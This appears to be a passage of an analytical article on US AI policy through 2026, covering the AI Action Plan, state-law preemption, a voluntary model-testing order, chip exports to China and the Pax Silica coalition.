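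The administration proposed exempting data centers from detailed environmental review, speeding up their permits and letting them use federal land. It also wanted to keep existing power plants from closing early and to connect new sources such as geothermal and nuclear power. The forum had put energy and minerals on its program that April. But Biden had also signed a 30-page order on building data centers on federal land, so the basic aim had support in both parties. Ball said the Trump administration put less emphasis on federal land than Biden had, because he doubted that land was the bottleneck and thought the government would make a bad landlord. He said public comments had taught him about power for data centers. Trump had said on *All-In* in 2024 that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI needed more energy.

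Helberg's group wanted AI grants and contracts, and the plan's proposals for government purchasing partly matched this. The administration proposed a system that would let any agency choose easily among several AI models, and it wanted every federal employee whose work could benefit to have access to one. The Pentagon was to list tasks to automate. These measures would bring AI companies more business, but Ball wrote that agencies could carry out the plan with the money they already had. The group had reportedly sought a large increase in federal money, whereas Trump said at the launch that private companies should make virtually all the large investments in AI infrastructure.

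The forum's speakers had also asked for foreign talent. The plan's two workforce sections cover training Americans, from schoolchildren to electricians, and contain nothing about recruiting researchers from abroad.

None of the forum's known demands match the plan's attack on "woke AI". The administration proposed to contract only with developers whose language models were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Trump had promised at the Iowa rally to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, and the Republican platform accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. This part of the plan therefore seems to have come from the party. It also places a new condition on companies that sell to the government,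 which a lobby against regulation would be unlikely to want.

### Overriding state laws

Helberg argued for preempting state AI laws in an essay for *The Republic*, a journal published by the Palantir Foundation, where he had been a fellow, according to the Revolving Door Project. He also criticized SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers test their models for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

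Congressional Republicans first tried to preempt state AI laws through a draft of their 2025 tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Congress dropped the moratorium before passing the bill that July. The AI Action Plan was milder. It called for agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding, but said the federal government should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. In his speech the day the plan was released, Trump went further and called for one federal standard that "supersedes all states", though he admitted that someone had warned him this was unpopular.

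Kratsios defended the idea on behalf of small companies. He told CSIS that a technology giant can hire enough lawyers to comply with different laws in California and Colorado, but a start-up probably cannot. This is a good argument for uniform rules but not for weak ones, since a strict federal law would spare start-ups the same trouble. Kratsios also conceded that the president could do little alone and that the solution required Congress.

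Trump nevertheless signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and Sacks promoted it. According to the privacy group EPIC, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" laws and seek to deny them broadband money. EPIC objected that the order offered no solutions to the harms AI causes. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) described populist Trump supporters pitching two alternative drafts to the White House, and reported that some Republican governors saw the official draft as a giveaway to AI companies at the expense of states' rights.

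Helberg's essay shows that he wanted preemption, but so did the president, Sacks and the Republicans who wrote the moratorium. In March 2026 the White House went back to Congress with a legislative framework, which Sacks promised to keep promoting when he stepped down as czar.

### The postponed security order

Pressure for federal rules grew that spring after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding ways into computer systems that the company limited its release. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

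Trump planned to sign the executive order on May 21, 2026, and had invited technology executives to watch. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after speaking with Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Musk's xAI and Zuckerberg's Meta both develop advanced models. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

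Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to a Politico report that Kahn cited, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down releases, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. The concern about a future administration is reasonable, since an existing program is easier to make mandatory than a new one. The claim about licensing and delays is less convincing, because two of the leading developers supported the plan and already shared models with the Commerce Department.

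The timing suggests that the calls mattered, but Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". Officials also disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should test models, and an industry source questioned why the Treasury would have a leading role. Neither account of the calls mentions the forum. Sacks had worked with it on the 2025 launch, but he, Musk and Zuckerberg could all reach the president without it.

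The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump privately signed an order on June 2 that gave developers the option of submitting new models for review by federal cybersecurity agencies (Roll Call, 2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". It also expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted. Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework, according to a summary by the lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026).

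Sources disagree about how much Sacks and the executives gained. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), called the signed order a scaled-back version of the May draft, with a 30-day review window. An editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described the text as nearly identical to a draft Politico published on May 22. Both can be right, because cutting the window from 90 days to 30 changes few words but removes two months of testing. The disclaimer about licensing may already have been in the draft that Sacks opposed. It would not reassure him much about the future anyway, since the next president could replace the order.

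### Federal rules in December 2026

Many Republicans wanted more than voluntary testing. In the week of the postponed signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists urged the president to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but Kahn noted that other polls also found that most Republicans feared AI's effect on jobs.

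In Congress, preemption became part of a bargain over safety rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years as part of a wider regulatory framework. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Helberg had wanted preemption and an end to Biden's safety testing. The Senate draft would give him preemption, but it would also create federal powers much stronger than the ones Trump revoked.

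Congress had not passed a federal standard by early December. Smith (2026) argued in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the Democrats' gains in the November midterms would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Until Congress passes a standard, federal policy on the most advanced models rests largely on Trump's executive orders and on developers' willingness to submit their models for testing.

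## Chip exports, China and Pax Silica

Nearly everyone who speaks at the forum wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but they disagree about whether selling American chips to China helps. Some want to deny China advanced chips, because AI developers need them in enormous numbers and China's own chip industry is still catching up. Others want as much of the world as possible to run on American technology, so that foreign developers depend on it and help pay for the next generation of chips.

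Hardly anyone objects to selling chips to allies. Selling to China is harder to judge because it depends on what Chinese companies would do without American chips. Withholding chips works if those companies would fall behind. But if they would buy from Huawei instead, American companies lose the sales and Huawei gains the revenue and experience it needs to compete abroad. Withholding chips could also work for a few years and then fail, so evidence from any one year is unlikely to settle the argument.

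### Who took which side

Sacks and Nvidia have argued for selling chips to China. In July 2025 Sacks defended sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, arguing that they would keep Huawei from facing no competition there. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that "to concede that market" was a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Mike Johnson and Jim Banks, the members of Congress who raised the subject at the forum's March 2026 conference, leaned towards denying China the chips.

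Helberg's position on chip exports to China is less clear. On January 29, 2026, at an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said, "We want everyone on the American stack", meaning the whole set of chips, models and applications. He conceded that exporting technology reduces the United States' lead, and said the government still had the same security concerns about high-end exports. He neither defended nor criticized the administration's decision two weeks earlier to ease chip sales to China. When a Politico reporter asked whether he was signaling a shift toward Beijing, he replied that they had spent at least half the conversation on China. He had also described his work as "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy", a milder position than the one he took before he held office. An under secretary can hardly contradict the president in public, so his silence on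 the chip sales is weak evidence of his views.

### From Biden's worldwide rule to the H200

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with three tiers of countries, and added controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The bureau said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", the research firm Kharon reported. Chip companies and allied governments had also protested, so the forum's network was at most one of many opponents.

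The administration's AI Action Plan that July offered something to both camps. It proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and applications, and enforcing export controls more strictly, including with features that would let officials check an exported chip's location. One of the orders Trump signed at the launch told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to put together such packages, which the government could then help finance. The order made wide sales of American technology to allies official policy but left open what Nvidia could sell in China.

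Trump decided that question in a series of deals. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15 percent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in China. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, in return for 25 percent. On January 15, 2026, BIS formally moved such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

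The conditions, published in the Federal Register (2026), cap processing performance and memory bandwidth at levels that allow the H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude the most advanced chips. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or displace production for them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

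BIS said the conditions were intended to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That goal would satisfy few people who want to deny China chips, since China could come dangerously close to the U.S. level without exceeding it. The cap is also generous for a chip that American companies have bought in large numbers.

The 25 percent took the form of a tariff, and Technopolis News reported that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect it. The January rule fits that arrangement because it eases only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries, where most of these chips are made, still face a presumption of denial.

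### The dispute at the March 2026 forum

Both governments had approved the sales by the time the forum met on March 24, 2026, and Munis described Nvidia as the conference's "unnamed culprit". House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the keynote and repeatedly asked the executives "to keep American technology American". He wanted their chips and data centers to stay in the United States and out of adversaries' hands. He asked them to voluntarily accept "some minor constraints" that foreign competitors would not face, although the House could have tried to require them.

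Senator Banks, a Republican, had a bill that would do so. His bipartisan GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would make companies certify that they had offered advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them, and would require a licence to sell such chips to "countries of concern". The January rule already demands a similar certification for the H200, so the bill would partly serve to put that requirement into law, where the Commerce Department could not relax it by itself. The Senate included the proposal in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version.

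Speakers were also concerned about smuggling. A week before the conference, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with orchestrating a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Opponents of chip sales to China can cite such cases as proof that the controls need better enforcement, while supporters can reply that legal sales at least leave a record. The alleged scheme also weakens the argument about Huawei, because if buyers in China were willing to pay for that many smuggled Nvidia chips, they did not consider the Chinese alternatives good enough.

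The investors and executives on stage were more hawkish than Nvidia but did not all want the same thing. Keith Rabois said Khosla Ventures would not consider investing in China. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, agreed with Banks about defending American technology but said the country also needed to "play offense".

The approval of chip sales is strong evidence against the idea that the forum runs Trump's technology policy. The forum was founded to oppose China and one of its founders held high office, yet Nvidia got its licences. However, the forum's network was not united against the sales. Huang had spoken at the forum's 2025 conference, and Sacks had worked with the forum on the launch of the AI Action Plan. Huang also had direct access to Trump, which most of the hawks lacked, and negotiated the H200 arrangement with him.

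### The November reversal

The hawks gained ground in November 2026, for reasons that had little to do with the forum. Huang resigned after reports of affairs, including one with an executive of Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to Derek Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Within days, BIS released a rule against Chinese companies renting time on American chips in other countries' data centers, which they had done for years.

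The rule took effect on November 19. Companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide if they know it will provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The threshold for significant computing power equals about 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling. Data centers that already serve such firms have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned operations there are exempt. It formally repealed most of Biden's rule as well.

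In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called this the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The scandal probably sped up the rule rather than inspiring it, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes a measure that people had long expected. BIS (2026) stated that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, neither of which Helberg works for. Agencies do not usually say this about their own regulations. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, welcomed the rule and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026). His statement is consistent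 with the H200 policy, because the H200 is no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the latest quarter and left Chinese data-center sales out of its next forecast. Harvey Jones, the new chair of Nvidia's board, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia thus stopped the H200 sales that the hawks opposed, although the government still allowed them.

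### Pax Silica

Helberg has had more freedom to act on Pax Silica, which he launched on December 12, 2025. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States that day, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January. By June the members also included India, Germany, the Netherlands, the Philippines, Kazakhstan and the European Union, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In July the coalition included the United States, 22 other countries and the EU, according to Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

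The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little and contains no sums of money, deadlines or penalties. Governments affirm a "shared vision" and say they intend to cooperate on investment security, minerals, chips, energy and data networks. They agree that they should reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control", and they promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Helberg told the Hudson Institute that he expected members to agree on which technologies and infrastructure were sensitive, so that the United States would not suddenly discover that a foreign military controlled a partner's biggest port.

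In 2024 Helberg's group wanted to move the AI supply chain to domestic manufacturers. Pax Silica also aims to reduce reliance on China, but it spreads much of the work among allies. Helberg still wants foreign investors to build factories in the United States. This policy has the clearest link to the forum of any in the administration, because Helberg, a founder of the forum, took office and acted on something close to his earlier request. But the idea was not his alone, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) notes that there were earlier attempts at such a coalition.

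Pax Silica's funding is less certain than the announcements suggest. On March 26, two days after Helberg announced his investment consortium at the forum, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found no record of how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. It gave applicants eight days to apply, and the public listing showed the program's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times cautioned that this discrepancy did not prove the money was missing.

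Helberg thinks private companies should build and run the projects while governments remove obstacles and create incentives. If he is right, a small public fund matters less, but partner countries would depend on investment decisions that neither they nor the State Department control.

The most contested project is an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila. It would be roughly the size of 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million liters of water a day (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*). More than 70 organizations have formed a network against it, arguing that it would strain water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. promised in July that the hub would bring "quality jobs", while critics warned that it could erode Philippine sovereignty (Seth, 2026, *Philippines,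 sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*).

Helberg's general answer to worries about sovereignty, in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), was that a country gains nothing by rebuilding technology that already exists elsewhere, and that 40 governments with 40 national AI models would achieve "synchronized mediocrity". He pointed out that the United States had bought its 5G equipment from allies and put its effort into the software that runs over the networks. His argument against duplication is reasonable, particularly for small countries, though it is easier to make from the country that owns most of the technology. It does not address the Ayta's complaint, which is about land.

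Helberg's approach to countries that deal with both the United States and China seems to have hardened. In January he rejected a "purity test" for partners and said that good relations with China would probably not keep countries such as Kazakhstan out of Pax Silica, since minerals were less sensitive than chips. Kazakhstan joined in June, then also signed up to China's rival AI framework. In August Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose between it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The department would not comment, and Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out. Because Pax Silica is not binding, Washington can do little to a country that ignores such a letter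 except leave it out of joint investments.

The latest declaration, signed in San Francisco on November 15, is more specific. Its signatories identified the kinds of technology and infrastructure they would protect and planned five working groups, roughly as Helberg had said in January that members needed to do. Only ten governments signed at first, including the United States and Singapore, with Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden expected to follow. Singapore was a founding member of the coalition and a trusted partner of the State Department, but the next day the Commerce Department's BIS filed its new rule, which treated Singapore as one of five countries with an elevated risk of chips leaking to China.

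### Curbs on Anthropic's models and talks with China

In early June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security without giving details. Anthropic complied, and foreign users regained access three weeks later. Helberg defended the ban to Seth, saying the government did not want cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States or allied countries.

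The worry about cyberattacks was serious, but the ban applied to British and Japanese users as much as Chinese ones, so it went far beyond denying technology to an adversary. Helberg's essay, published the same month as the ban, urged allies not to build their own models, but the ban gave them a good reason to want some.

Meanwhile, after a summit in September, the administration announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military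 decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Countries can talk to a rival about shared dangers while competing against it, as American and Soviet arms negotiators showed, but such talks are harder to reconcile with the August draft letter. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US official told Reuters it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative with "a competing vision for AI". Joining China's framework is a bigger step than holding talks, but a government like Kazakhstan's could fairly ask why Washington may negotiate with Beijing over AI while its partners must choose a side.
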